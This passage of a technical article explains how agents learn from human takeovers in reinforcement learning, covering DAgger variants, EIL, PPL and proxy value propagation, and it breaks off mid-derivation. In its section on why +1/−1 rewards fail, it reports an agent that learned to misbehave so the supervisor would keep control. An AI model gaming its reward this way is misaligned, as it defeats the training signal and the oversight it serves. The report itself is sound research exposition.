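# Learning from human interventions in reinforcement learning, and the human effort it takes

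## What does an intervention tell a learning agent?

In learning from human interventions, a person, called the supervisor, trains an artificial agent by watching it act and taking over the controls when it goes wrong. The agent may be a simulated car, a character in a game or a robot arm. The approach draws on the older fields of imitation learning, in which a program copies recorded human behaviour, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

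A neural network that has only begun to learn might keep a simulated car in its lane for twenty seconds, a little unevenly, and then drift toward the verge. The supervisor presses a button on the gamepad, steers for three seconds until the car is back in the lane, and lets go. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) ran many of the experiments for *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* in MetaDrive, a simulator that advances in steps of a tenth of a second. At that rate, the log of this episode would hold 200 steps under the agent's control, followed by 30 under the supervisor's.

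### Three signals in one takeover

The most obvious information in the log is the correction, which consists of thirty road situations, each paired with the steering and throttle that a competent driver chose. Interactive imitation learning trains the agent to reproduce those choices. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) illustrate a weakness of copying with a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that imitates this driver learns to brake at the last moment, though it would do better to avoid the situation altogether.

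That better lesson comes from the timing. The supervisor took over at step 201 and not at step 100, so something had probably gone wrong by then, even if the steering that followed was clumsy. People often find it easier to detect a mistake than to correct it well, and Luo, Dong and colleagues base their method on that difference. Timing is informative in robot manipulation too. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, start from the observation that operators tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, a stage of the task with little room for error, and hand back control once it is through. The timing of their takeovers therefore shows which parts of the task are hard.

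An agent can also learn from the steps where the supervisor does not intervene. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, assume that the expert regards some region of behaviour as "good enough", leaves the robot alone inside it, and takes over as soon as the robot leaves it. Under this assumption, most steps without a takeover indicate weak approval. The approval is weak because the supervisor might have driven differently but saw no need to interfere.

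Trouble usually starts before a person responds to it, so Spencer and colleagues mark the last stretch before a takeover as bad. For their one-tenth-scale car, they chose 15 steps, the number the car's controller planned ahead. With the same window, the simulated episode splits into 185 good-enough steps, 15 bad ones and 30 to copy. The bad stretch can also continue into the correction. At step 201, the supervisor's steering is right but the car is still at the edge of the road, so the agent should learn to copy the steering without learning to drive to the edge.

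All this assumes that the supervisor is paying attention and reacting to what the agent has just done. If the supervisor had looked away for those twenty seconds, the absence of a takeover would be no evidence about the agent's actions. Real takeovers also fit the model less neatly. In the human data that *Q-OIL* (2026) analyses, they followed stretches of stalled progress rather than single bad actions.

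### The terms of reinforcement learning

At each step the agent observes a *state* s (here the car's speed, its heading and its distance from the road's edge) and takes an *action* a (here steering and throttle). Its *policy*, π, is the rule that turns states into actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action also earns a *reward* r, a number that scores the result, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. Peng and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward three seconds away keeps about 74% of its weight and one ten seconds away about 37%.

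The *value function* Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s,a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An agent with a good estimate of Q can act well by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest value. To get that estimate, *temporal-difference (TD) learning* moves the value of one step toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′:

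Q(s,a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′,a′)

Suppose the only reward is 10, for arriving at the destination. The final action gets a value of 10, the action before it 9.9, and the action thirty steps before the final one 7.4. Repeated updates carry the value backward along the route to decisions the agent made long before it arrived. Some intervention methods use the same mechanism without a reward. They assign *proxy values* to the supervisor's choices and use TD learning to spread them.

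The agent stores its past states, actions and next states in a *replay buffer* and trains on random batches from it, so it can use one drive for many updates. This requires *off-policy learning*, or learning from actions that the current policy did not choose. The TD update above allows this because the rule does not depend on who chose the action. Some records in the buffer come from earlier, worse versions of the agent, and in the example, thirty records come from the supervisor.

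### Shared control

Two parties now produce the actions, and Peng and colleagues describe the arrangement in one formula. The behaviour policy π_b gives the action that the car actually executes:

π_b(a|s) = (1 − I(s,a_n)) · δ(a − a_n) + I(s,a_n) · π_h(a|s)

Here a_n is the action that the agent proposes (n for novice), π_h is the supervisor's policy (h for human), and δ puts all the probability on the agent's proposal. The *intervention rule* I(s,a_n) is either 0 or 1. When it is 0, the second term vanishes and the car executes a_n. When it is 1, the first term vanishes and the car executes the supervisor's action, a_h.

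The rule idealises the human supervisor by taking the agent's proposed action as an input, as if the supervisor could inspect each proposal before the car carried it out. Peng and colleagues could arrange that only in MiniGrid, a grid-based puzzle world without time pressure. In the driving tasks there was no time to display the agent's action and wait for a response, so the supervisors judged by what they could see the car doing.

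The log of a takeover contains both the agent's rejected action and the supervisor's action, but it shows the outcome of only the supervisor's. In driving, for example, it doesn't show where the car would have gone without the takeover.

### Why not write down a reward and let the agent practise?

MetaDrive comes with a hand-written reward. It gives 1 for each metre of progress along the route and up to 0.1 per step for speed. At the end of an episode, it adds 10 for arriving or subtracts 5 for leaving the road. The collision penalty has a weight of 5, so a collision cancels about five metres of progress. Few drivers could say whether that is the right trade-off, and the formula has no term for jerky steering or for passing too close to a parked car. An agent that maximises such a score may find behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. On a physical robot, someone also has to build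 a way to score each attempt.

Learning from interventions relies on the supervisor to judge the agent's behaviour against an objective, but the supervisor can object to jerky steering without assigning it a numerical penalty. Peng and colleagues told their supervisors what the task was and how the tests would measure success, and hid those measures only from the agent. What the agent learns depends on the supervisor's judgement, including any mistakes the supervisor makes.

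The other reason for supervision is that trial and error takes time and does damage. Peng and colleagues trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms for a million steps each in MetaDrive, about 28 hours of simulated driving. The agents trained with TD3 crashed about 1,740 times on average, those trained with SAC about 2,760 times, and those trained with PPO about 24,340 times, or once every four seconds. After training, the agents reached the destination in 69% to 82% of test drives. In CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, agents trained with PPO and TD3 had no successful test drives after a million steps. On hardware, such practice would also use up robots. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that each trial on hardware takes time and supervision, causes wear, and requires a reset of the scene.

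With a person at the keyboard, an agent in MetaDrive crashed about 77 times in 40,000 training steps. TD3 crashed far more in total over its million steps, but its average rate per step was slightly lower, and most of those steps came after its clumsy early training. Much of the reduction in crashes therefore comes from needing only one twenty-fifth as many steps.

### Who decides when the supervisor steps in

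In the example, the supervisor decided when to intervene. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calls such methods *human-gated*, and they require the supervisor to watch throughout. In *robot-gated* methods, the agent decides when to call the supervisor, who can do something else in the meantime.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) defines a human-gated rule as a function of the state, the agent's action and the action the human would prefer. A robot-gated rule can use only the state and the agent's action, because the human hasn't yet been asked for a better action. Once the human has taken over, the preferred action is visible, and a separate rule can compare it with the agent's proposed action to decide when to hand back control.

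Robot gating also removes two of the three signals, leaving only the correction. The timing of a takeover reflects the agent's own estimate of trouble rather than a human judgement, and a step that nobody watched carries no approval. Spencer and colleagues also object on practical grounds that people are sensitive to delay and timing when control changes hands, and that sporadic demands for real-time input can burden them more than uninterrupted driving and can make the vehicle unstable. They concede that human gating reduces the strain of staying alert but doesn't remove it.

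### Measures of effort

Researchers report human effort in several ways, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

*Human steps* are the time steps when the supervisor is in control; papers often call this human data usage. The *intervention rate* is human steps divided by all training steps. In Peng and colleagues' keyboard experiment, the supervisors were in control for 14,600 of 40,000 steps, a rate of 37%. With a gamepad, the same method in the same simulator used 7,400 human steps, or 19%. Comparisons between algorithms are therefore hard to interpret unless the supervisors used the same controls.

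The *number of interventions* matters separately, because each one interrupts somebody. *LazyDAgger* (2021) proposed counting these switches of control as a measure of burden, and Hoque and colleagues combine them with the length of the corrections:

burden = C · (L + I)

C is the expected number of switches to human control, L is the delay each switch adds, in time steps, and I here is the number of supervisor actions per intervention (not the intervention rule above). If L is 20 steps, one correction of 30 steps comes to 50, while ten corrections of 3 steps come to 230, although both involve 30 human steps. The formula doesn't count the time between interventions, which is reasonable if the supervisor is elsewhere until the agent calls, but wrong if the supervisor has to keep watching.

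*Watching time* fills that gap by counting all the time the supervisor must pay attention, whether or not they are in control. Fatigue limits this time, as Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, and so does money.

*Reported stress* comes from questionnaires. Peng and colleagues asked five participants to rate each method from 1 to 5, with lower scores meaning more stress. Stress need not follow the intervention rate. In the keyboard experiment, people were in control for 79% of the steps with intervention weighted regression, an imitation method, yet they rated it 4.5, close to the 4.7 for the method with the 37% rate. Supervising an agent that jitters or swerves without warning can be more tiring than driving the car oneself.

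An invented example shows how far the measures can differ. Two agents each train for 40,000 steps at ten steps per second, and each receives forty corrections of three seconds. One agent's supervisor watches the whole run, while the other's comes only when called and needs ten seconds each time to take in the scene.

| Measure | Watches throughout | Comes when called |
|---|---|---|
| Number of interventions | 40 | 40 |
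| Human steps | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Intervention rate | 3% | 3% |
| Watching time | 66 min 40 s | 8 min 40 s |

A paper that reported only the first three rows would make the two jobs look identical, though one takes more than an hour of attention and the other under nine minutes. Published results can also leave out the total time people spend. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) trained robots on eight manipulation tasks over four rounds of corrections. The time under human control per episode fell by 72% from the first round to the last, but operators kept supervising throughout, and the team has not yet measured their total time.

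## How do imitation methods learn from interventions?

*Behaviour cloning*, the oldest form of imitation, needs no interventions. A person performs the task while a computer records each state s and the person's action a, and a neural network learns to predict the action from the state. For steering and other continuous actions, training usually minimises the squared error ‖π(s) − a‖² over the recording, where π(s) is the network's prediction. A clone that matches the recording almost perfectly can still drive off the road, so interactive methods keep this kind of training but collect data while the agent is acting.

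### Why small errors compound

Unlike an image classifier's mistakes, a driving policy's mistakes change the inputs it receives next. If the policy steers slightly wide, the car ends up nearer to the verge than the person ever drove, where the recording has no examples. The policy is then more likely to make another error, which may carry the car further out.

Suppose that on states from the person's own driving, the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε per step, that a drive lasts T steps, and that each bad step costs 1. The chance that the first mistake falls on step t is at most ε. In the worst case the clone never finds its way back, so all T − t + 1 steps from there on are bad. Summing over every possible first mistake gives

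expected cost ≤ ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the bound as εT² in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and point to problems where the cost does grow as T².

With an error rate of ε = 0.01 and T = 100 steps, which is ten seconds in MetaDrive, the clone would make one mistake on average if mistakes had no aftermath. The bound εT² is 100, which guarantees nothing about a drive of 100 steps. If the first mistake ruins every step after it, the expected number of bad steps is about 37. Ross and colleagues also quote an exact formula for a sequence-prediction problem in which each output is the input for the next prediction. With the same numbers, that formula gives about 29 mistakes. The quadratic growth is easier to see at lower error rates. With ε = 0.001 and no recovery, doubling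 the drive from 100 to 200 steps raises the expected number of bad steps from 4.9 to 18.8.

### DAgger

To remove the mismatch between training and driving, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The supervisor performs the task, and the agent clones the recording.
2. The agent performs the task with its current policy. For every state it visits, the supervisor supplies the action they would have taken there.
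3. The agent adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains again on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the final choice is the policy that does best in validation.

In an optional variant, the system executes the supervisor's action with probability β at each step, and the agent's action otherwise. β decreases from round to round.

The guarantee for DAgger measures ε on the states that the agent itself visits, so ε already includes the effect of drifting off course. What remains is the price of each mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor drives from the next step onward. The proof starts with a drive that the agent controls throughout, gives the last step to the supervisor, then the last two steps, and so on until the supervisor drives the whole way. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most u times the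 probability that the two would choose differently at that step. Adding up T replacements gives

agent's expected cost ≤ supervisor's expected cost + uεT

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 1 if the car recovers from a mistake in one step, and at most 5 if it needs five steps. On a road along a cliff, where one mistake could ruin the whole drive, u would be 100 and the bound would be no better than the one for cloning.

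The two bounds also use different values of ε. DAgger needs one policy that does well on the data from all rounds, including the unusual situations that weak early versions of the agent got into. If those situations are harder to learn than normal driving, setting ε to 0.01 in both formulas makes DAgger look better than it should. The full theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round and a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT.

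### What later theory changed

For years, researchers cited the T² bound as the reason to prefer interactive methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can do better than the bound suggests. Their analysis uses the logarithmic loss, −log π(a|s), which penalises the network for giving the recorded action a low probability. The performance lost by cloning grows only linearly with T if the supervisor always makes the same choice in the same state, one network serves all time steps, and that network can represent the supervisor's policy. Without further assumptions about the class of policies, no interactive method can improve on this. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, such as when the supervisor's policy is hard for the network to represent.

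Their result counts complete demonstrations. Interactive imitation looks better when labelled states are counted instead, which is closer to the human steps that intervention studies report. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that a variant of DAgger needs fewer labelled states than cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. Interaction also does better in its experiments, provided that an interactive label takes only modestly more effort than one from a demonstration.

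Cloning errors can compound faster when actions are continuous, as in steering. In the worst case, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), they grow exponentially with the length of the task, and longer demonstrations do not prevent this. But in tests by Foster and colleagues on a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, cloning did not get worse as the task got longer. Changing how the policy predicts actions may also help. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that predicting the demonstrator's actions from past states as well as the current one reduces compounding without any intervention.

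### Letting the supervisor take the wheel

DAgger suits a supervisor that is a computer program, which can label any state instantly, but the labelling is laborious for people. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* gives the example of a 30-second manipulation task with 20 control steps per second. A human supervisor would have to label 600 states for every attempt and estimate the right arm movement in each.

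Labelling during the drive is no easier, because people steer by watching how the vehicle responds, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger*. If the agent has full control, the supervisor's steering has no effect. If a coin toss decides who has control at every step, the car follows only some of the supervisor's inputs, which feels like a lag in the steering. People then overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when they try to steady an aircraft and make it oscillate, and the agent learns from the overcorrections.

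In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the agent drives the car until the supervisor judges that it has left the safe states. The supervisor then takes over, brings the car back to a safe state and decides when to return control. The dataset contains only the steps under human control and an initial set of ordinary demonstrations, and the agent trains on it by behavioral cloning.

Kelly and colleagues compared the three methods on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled steps and added roughly 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the others. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the supervisor's share of control was small, and the team suspects that perceived lag had made the labels worse. They repeated the comparison on a full-size car with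 simulated obstacles. Over about a kilometre of test driving, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Over a similar distance, DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, while HG-DAgger's did neither. Because there were so few events, Kelly and colleagues treat the real-car result only as a reason for further tests.

The researchers also used the takeovers to estimate risk. They recorded how much the outputs of the networks that made up the agent disagreed each time the supervisor stepped in, and set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values. When simulated drives started in states above the threshold, the agent collided about 12 times as often per metre as when they started below it. In later robot-gated methods, the robot uses similar estimates to decide when to call for help.

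### What HG-DAgger throws away

HG-DAgger discards everything the agent did on its own. Spencer and colleagues constructed a small example of how this can go wrong. An agent turns left at one junction, which leads into trouble, and the supervisor takes over at a second junction to show the least bad way out. The dataset has a label for the second junction but none for the first, so an agent that always turns left at the first and then copies the rescue fits the data perfectly, yet needs rescuing every time. The example shows a gap in the takeover data, but the full method may not fail this way, because the initial demonstrations would probably cover the first junction.

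The other methods in this section keep the agent's data, but use it in different ways.

### Intervention Weighted Regression

Mandlekar and colleagues were concerned that discarding the agent's data would make its behaviour change too much between rounds. A retrained robot that approaches a coffee machine from a new angle will make new mistakes, and the corrections collected for the old ones will no longer help. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), therefore clones both the supervisor's actions and the agent's own. It stores them separately and draws equal numbers from each store for every training batch:

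loss = ‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²

The subscript I marks steps under the human's control, and R marks steps under the robot's. In a log with 200 robot steps and 30 human steps, the human steps make up 13% of the data but half of each batch, so each one counts 6.7 times as much as a robot step. The robot's data keeps the new policy close to the old one, while the extra weight on the human's corrections trains the new policy to get through the difficult stages.

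The weakness of this rule is that the robot also copies the actions that led to the takeover. IWR relies on the heavier weight of the corrections to offset those actions.

The team tested IWR in simulation on two tasks, threading a rod through a ring and loading a coffee machine. Human operators watched a video stream in a web browser and took over by moving a smartphone. Each operator started with 30 demonstrations and then completed three rounds of interventions. Together, the three rounds added about as many human steps as the demonstrations. For comparison, the operators also provided the same number of human steps in further full demonstrations.

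| Training data and method | Threading (one operator) | Coffee machine (three operators) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

These success rates come from each run's best checkpoint, so they are all probably somewhat optimistic. HG-DAgger did no better than extra demonstrations on the threading task, so interventions were not always a better use of human time. Keeping the agent's data without rebalancing it gave 74.7%, which suggests that the gain came from the weighting. Mandlekar and colleagues also trained IWR on the data that operators had collected while using HG-DAgger, and it again reached 87.3% on threading, so its advantage came from the training rule rather than from luckier data.

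### Expert Intervention Learning

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) is the method behind the split into good-enough steps, a bad stretch before the takeover, and corrections. It turns each label into a constraint on a score Q(s,a). This score works like a cost, so lower is better, and the agent picks the action with the lowest score. Spencer and colleagues impose three constraints:

- For a good-enough step, Q(s,a) must be at or below a threshold B.
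- For a bad step, Q(s,a) must be above B.
- For a correction, the supervisor's action must score lower than every other action available in that state.

The constraints on good and bad steps compare scores with B, while the constraint on corrections only ranks the actions within one state. A correction at the edge of the road can therefore satisfy both kinds, because every action there may score above B and the supervisor's can still score lowest.

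Training replaces each hard constraint with a penalty that grows with the size of the violation:

- good enough: max(0, Q(s,a) − B)
- bad: max(0, B − Q(s,a))
- correction: the sum of max(0, Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)) over the other actions a′

The experiments set B to 0. A good-enough step with a score of 0.4 then adds 0.4 to the loss, and one with a score of −0.3 adds nothing. The loss therefore doesn't push the agent to match the supervisor exactly once its behaviour is acceptable. The total loss adds the penalties for good and bad steps to λ times the penalty for corrections, with λ = 1 in the experiments. EIL becomes HG-DAgger if only the penalty for corrections is kept. If that penalty is dropped instead, the agent could learn from a supervisor who only presses an emergency stop.

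Spencer and colleagues call Q an action-value function, but it is not a value function in the reinforcement learning sense, because EIL doesn't require the scores of successive steps to agree. EIL therefore has no counterpart to the TD update, which carries value backward. Instead, it uses a fixed window before each takeover to carry the signal from the takeover back to earlier steps.

Their one-tenth-scale car chose among 64 short, preset manoeuvres. The score was a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. A human supervisor trained it to take a sharp right turn:

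| Method | Human steps until no collisions | Total steps until no collisions | Final jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | not reached after 1,680 | not reached after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger stopped colliding sooner and with less human control, but it weaved from side to side because most of its data was abrupt rescues. EIL drove more smoothly because its data also included ordinary driving the supervisor had accepted. In simulation, where a program acted as a perfectly consistent supervisor, EIL learned more efficiently than HG-DAgger, measured by either human steps or total steps.

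EIL uses a simple rule to decide what behavior is acceptable and when trouble began. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes the bad period as lasting until shortly before the driver hands back control, because drivers react late and their rescues rarely go smoothly. *MILE* (2025) replaces the fixed rules with a model of how interventions arise and how satisfied the supervisor is with the agent.

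### Predictive Preference Learning

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) log each takeover with a prediction of where the car would have gone without it. Their method, PPL, uses the predicted path to help the supervisor decide whether to take over, and then as training data.

Once a second, or every ten steps, the agent proposes an action. A predictor calculates where the car would go if it repeated that action for the next ten steps, and the screen shows the path as a row of dots, green if safe and red if it leads to a crash. The supervisor can then take over before the car is in danger. In most experiments the predictor was a copy of the simulator. Real driving has no simulator to copy, so the team also tried a simple formula for vehicle motion that assumes all other traffic stands still.

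If the supervisor always takes over while the car is still safe, ordinary cloning gets no examples from the dangerous states the agent was heading for. PPL supplies them from the predicted path. At each step under human control, it records the supervisor's action a_h and the action a_n that the agent would have taken. It then stores the preference for a_h over a_n for the current state and each of the next L predicted states. With L = 4, a three-second correction of 30 steps produces 150 preference pairs without requiring more human steps.

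PPL takes both actions in a pair from the current state, because nobody knows what the supervisor would do in a predicted state. Suppose the agent is heading for a parked car and the supervisor steers left. PPL assumes that 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds later, steering left would still have been better than carrying on. That is plausible for a short time, but further ahead the right response might be to brake.

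The agent trains on the sum of two losses:

L_BC = −E[log π(a_h|s)], over the states where the supervisor was in control

L_pref = −E[log σ(β log π(a_h|s̃) − β log π(a_n|s̃))], over the states s̃ in the preference pairs

The first loss is ordinary cloning. In the second, σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β (unrelated to DAgger's β) is a constant set to 0.1. If the policy considers both actions equally likely, the second loss is 0.69. If it considers the supervisor's action a hundred times as likely, the loss falls to 0.49. This loss pushes the agent away from a_n, but it depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so a policy can achieve a low loss while giving both actions a tiny probability and doing something else. The cloning loss keeps the policy close to what the supervisor did.

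### The bound on the preference horizon

The choice of L involves a trade-off, which Cai and colleagues express in a theorem. The gap between the long-run reward of the supervisor's policy and that of the agent's policy is of order

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε measures how much the trained agent's preference loss exceeds the supervisor's, so it is not the error rate from the DAgger bound. The *label error* δ_pref measures how much the copied pairs differ from the pairs that would result if the supervisor and the agent each chose an action in every predicted state. The *coverage error* δ_dist measures how much the states in the preference data differ from the states the agent visits when driving alone. A larger L adds more of the states the agent was heading for, which lowers the coverage error, but it also copies each correction to states further from where the supervisor made it, which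 raises the label error.

The formal version multiplies these terms by U/(1 − γ), where U is the largest difference in value that a single choice of action can make. U plays much the same role as u in the DAgger bound, and when γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies it by 100. The formal version also has a term that depends on β and remains even if all three errors are zero. The coverage error can stay large because an agent that drives well spends most of its time in states where nobody took over, and those states never enter the preference data. The theorem explains why some intermediate L should work best, but the best value can't be calculated from it.

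### Which parts of the method matter

Cai and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the method at a time in the driving simulator MetaDrive. In place of a human supervisor, they used a network that had been trained for 20 million steps and completed 83% of its own test drives. It took over whenever the car was predicted to crash, leave the road or drive too slowly. They trained each variant for 10,000 steps.

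| Variant | Supervisor steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1,800 | 0.81 |
| Simple motion formula as predictor | 1,900 | 0.78 |
| Cloning loss only | 2,000 | 0.42 |
| Preference loss only | 5,800 | 0.04 |
| Cloning the copied corrections, with no rejected actions | 1,900 | 0.36 |
| Random action in place of the supervisor's | 2,200 | 0.45 |
| Random action in place of the agent's | 2,300 | 0.38 |

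The two losses are far more effective together than either is alone. The variant that clones the copied corrections treats the supervisor's action as correct in every predicted state, and it did slightly worse than ignoring those states. The same copied actions helped a great deal when the agent only had to prefer them to its own. This fits the idea behind the method, since steering left may be the wrong response 0.4 seconds later but still be better than driving on into the parked car.

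The choice of preference loss also matters. Direct Preference Optimization, a loss widely used to train language models, did about as well at 0.80, but it needed a reference policy trained on 10,000 steps of demonstrations. Two other preference losses reached only 0.35 and 0.32, below cloning alone.

Success in MetaDrive rose as L increased from 2 to 4 and fell when L was larger. With L between 3 and 5, the agent did better after 10,000 steps than proxy value propagation, Peng and colleagues' value-based method, did after 15,000. The best L depends on the task, and the team used 6 for a robot that places a metal ring over a peg. Accurate prediction was less critical. In MetaDrive and a table-wiping task, PPL still outperformed the other methods when the predicted states had random errors of up to 25% of their size, though in the ring task it tolerated errors only half as large.

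How much effort PPL saved depended on the task. In the table-wiping task with a simulated supervisor, it reached 80% success with 200 supervisor steps, while the other interactive methods used at least 2,300 and stayed below 60%. In the ring task, it used 48,000 supervisor steps, about as many as EIL and proxy value propagation, but had a higher success rate, 51% compared with their 25% and 35%.

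All of these experiments ran in simulation, including those with human supervisors. The ablations used a simulated supervisor, which doesn't get tired or misread a screen, so they can't show whether the predicted path makes a human supervisor's job easier. Cai and colleagues also assume that the supervisor always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately. Human corrections are often poorer than this, and with L = 4, PPL would copy each poor one into four further states.

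## How does proxy value propagation turn interventions into values?

In proxy value propagation (PVP), Peng and colleagues give each correction a value of +1 and the action it replaced a value of −1. TD learning without a reward spreads these values to the steps where nobody intervened. Unlike EIL, PVP does not label a fixed window of steps before each takeover as bad.

### The method step by step

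During training, the program repeats four steps:

1. The car executes the agent's action a_n or, during a takeover, the supervisor's action a_h.
2. The program stores what happened. A step without intervention goes into the *novice buffer* as (s, a_n, s′). A step under human control goes into the *human buffer* as (s, a_n, a_h, s′), where s′ is the state that a_h led to.
3. The program draws equal numbers of steps from the two buffers and updates the value network Q.
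4. It adjusts the policy toward actions with a higher Q.

The value network trains on the sum of two losses. The first uses only the human buffer and fits the labels directly:

J_PV = E[(Q(s,a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s,a_n) + 1)²]

The second is the usual TD loss without the reward, and it uses both buffers:

J_TD = E[(Q(s,a) − γ · max Q̂(s′,a′))²]

Here a is the action the car executed, and Q̂ is a slowly updated copy of the value network, which keeps the target from shifting with every update. A network that gave every action a value of zero would have a TD loss of zero, so this loss only spreads the values that come from the labels. The simulated drive with 200 agent steps and 30 human steps provides 60 labels, two for each human step, while all 230 steps enter the TD loss.

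IWR also draws half of each batch from human steps. PVP does so to prevent forgetting, because takeovers become rare as the agent improves and ordinary driving fills the memory. Without balancing, the agent sometimes failed to accelerate at the start of an episode even though the supervisor had shown it how several times. Pulling away takes only a few steps, so the data contained few examples of it.

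The agent's policy is deterministic, so it always chooses the same action in the same state. Reinforcement learning algorithms often add random variation to the agent's actions so that it explores. Peng and colleagues left this out because supervisors found a jittery agent exhausting to monitor and correct.

### What is the step before a takeover worth?

Suppose that the agent's action at step 200 takes the car from s to s′, and the supervisor takes over at s′. Once the value network fits the labels, Q(s′,a_h) is +1 and Q(s′,a_n) is −1. The max in the TD loss selects the larger value, so the target for step 200 is

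Q(s,a) = 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

The action that brought the car to the edge of the road is therefore worth almost as much as the correction.

In MiniGrid, where the agent picks from a short list of actions, PVP uses the max as written and learns with DQN, a standard algorithm for such tasks. For driving, it builds on TD3, described in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018). TD3 computes its target from the action that the agent's policy would choose at s′, plus a little random noise, rather than searching through every possible steering angle. It uses the lower of two value networks' estimates for that action.

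The value of step 200 then depends on what the agent has learned so far. Early in training, the agent would still do something close to a_n at s′, so the target is near −0.99. Once it has learned the correction, it would do something close to a_h, and the target rises to nearly +0.99. Earlier steps follow, with another factor of 0.99 for each step back:

| Step | Steps before the takeover | Value while the agent repeats its mistake | Value once it copies the correction |
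|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | −0.99 | +0.99 |
| 186 | 15 | −0.86 | +0.86 |
| 101 | 100 | −0.37 | +0.37 |

These figures come from the equations, not from a trained network, and they assume that the agent would still choose the same actions on the way to s′.

At first, the negative values push the agent away from the steps that led into trouble. This effect disappears once the agent learns the correction. That is reasonable if the agent can now recover every time, but no lasting penalty remains for drifting to the edge. Discounting even makes drifting slightly attractive. An action that leads straight to a state with a learned correction is worth 0.99, while one that keeps the car in its lane and reaches such a state thirty steps later is worth 0.74.

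The human buffer also contains ordinary driving, which reduces this problem. Peng and colleagues advised participants to drive the first one or two episodes entirely by themselves, so some states in the middle of the lane also have actions labelled +1. Other methods deal more directly with the steps before a takeover. RLIF penalises the last of these steps, and *Q-OIL* uses a second value network to keep its bonus for corrections from spreading back to them.

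The two losses can also push the correction's value toward different targets. Early in training, the label pulls Q(s,a_h) toward +1, but the TD target is about −0.99 if the agent would make another mistake in the next state. With equal weights, Q(s,a_h) settles close to 0, still well above the −1 for a_n. The policy therefore moves toward the correction, and the TD targets rise as it does.

### Why a reward of +1 and −1 fails

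If the agent received a reward of +1 for each of the supervisor's actions and −1 for each action that the supervisor overrides, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could learn only from the +1. A TD update requires the state that an action led to, and the log contains that state only for the supervisor's action, a_h. Trying the overridden action, a_n, afterwards to find out where it leads could mean driving off the road.

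An agent that earns +1 for every step under human control does best by misbehaving so that the human keeps control. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about 3 for a 3-step correction, 26 for a 30-step correction, and 100 for permanent human control. In a preliminary trial, Peng and colleagues found that the agent kept misbehaving so that the supervisor would take over, and it learned nothing useful however much the supervisor intervened.

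PVP can use the overridden action because fitting Q(s,a_n) to −1 requires no next state. Its labels also reduce what the agent gains from a takeover. A correction has a value of about 1 whether it lasts 3 steps or 30, and an agent that repeats the overridden action gets −1 in a state where it could get +1.

### The link to Conservative Q-Learning

PVP's label loss closely resembles part of Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Such an agent can overestimate an action that is missing from the data and then choose it because of the overestimate. It can't try the action and discover the mistake. CQL adds a term that lowers the values of actions the policy would choose and raises the values of actions in the data:

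loss = α · (E[Q(s,a)] over the policy's actions − E[Q(s,a)] over the data's actions) + ½ · E[(TD error)²]

The constant α sets the strength of the added term.

To see the connection, write q_h for Q(s,a_h) and q_n for Q(s,a_n), and multiply out PVP's label loss:

(q_h − 1)² + (q_n + 1)² = 2(q_n − q_h) + (q_h² + q_n²) + 2

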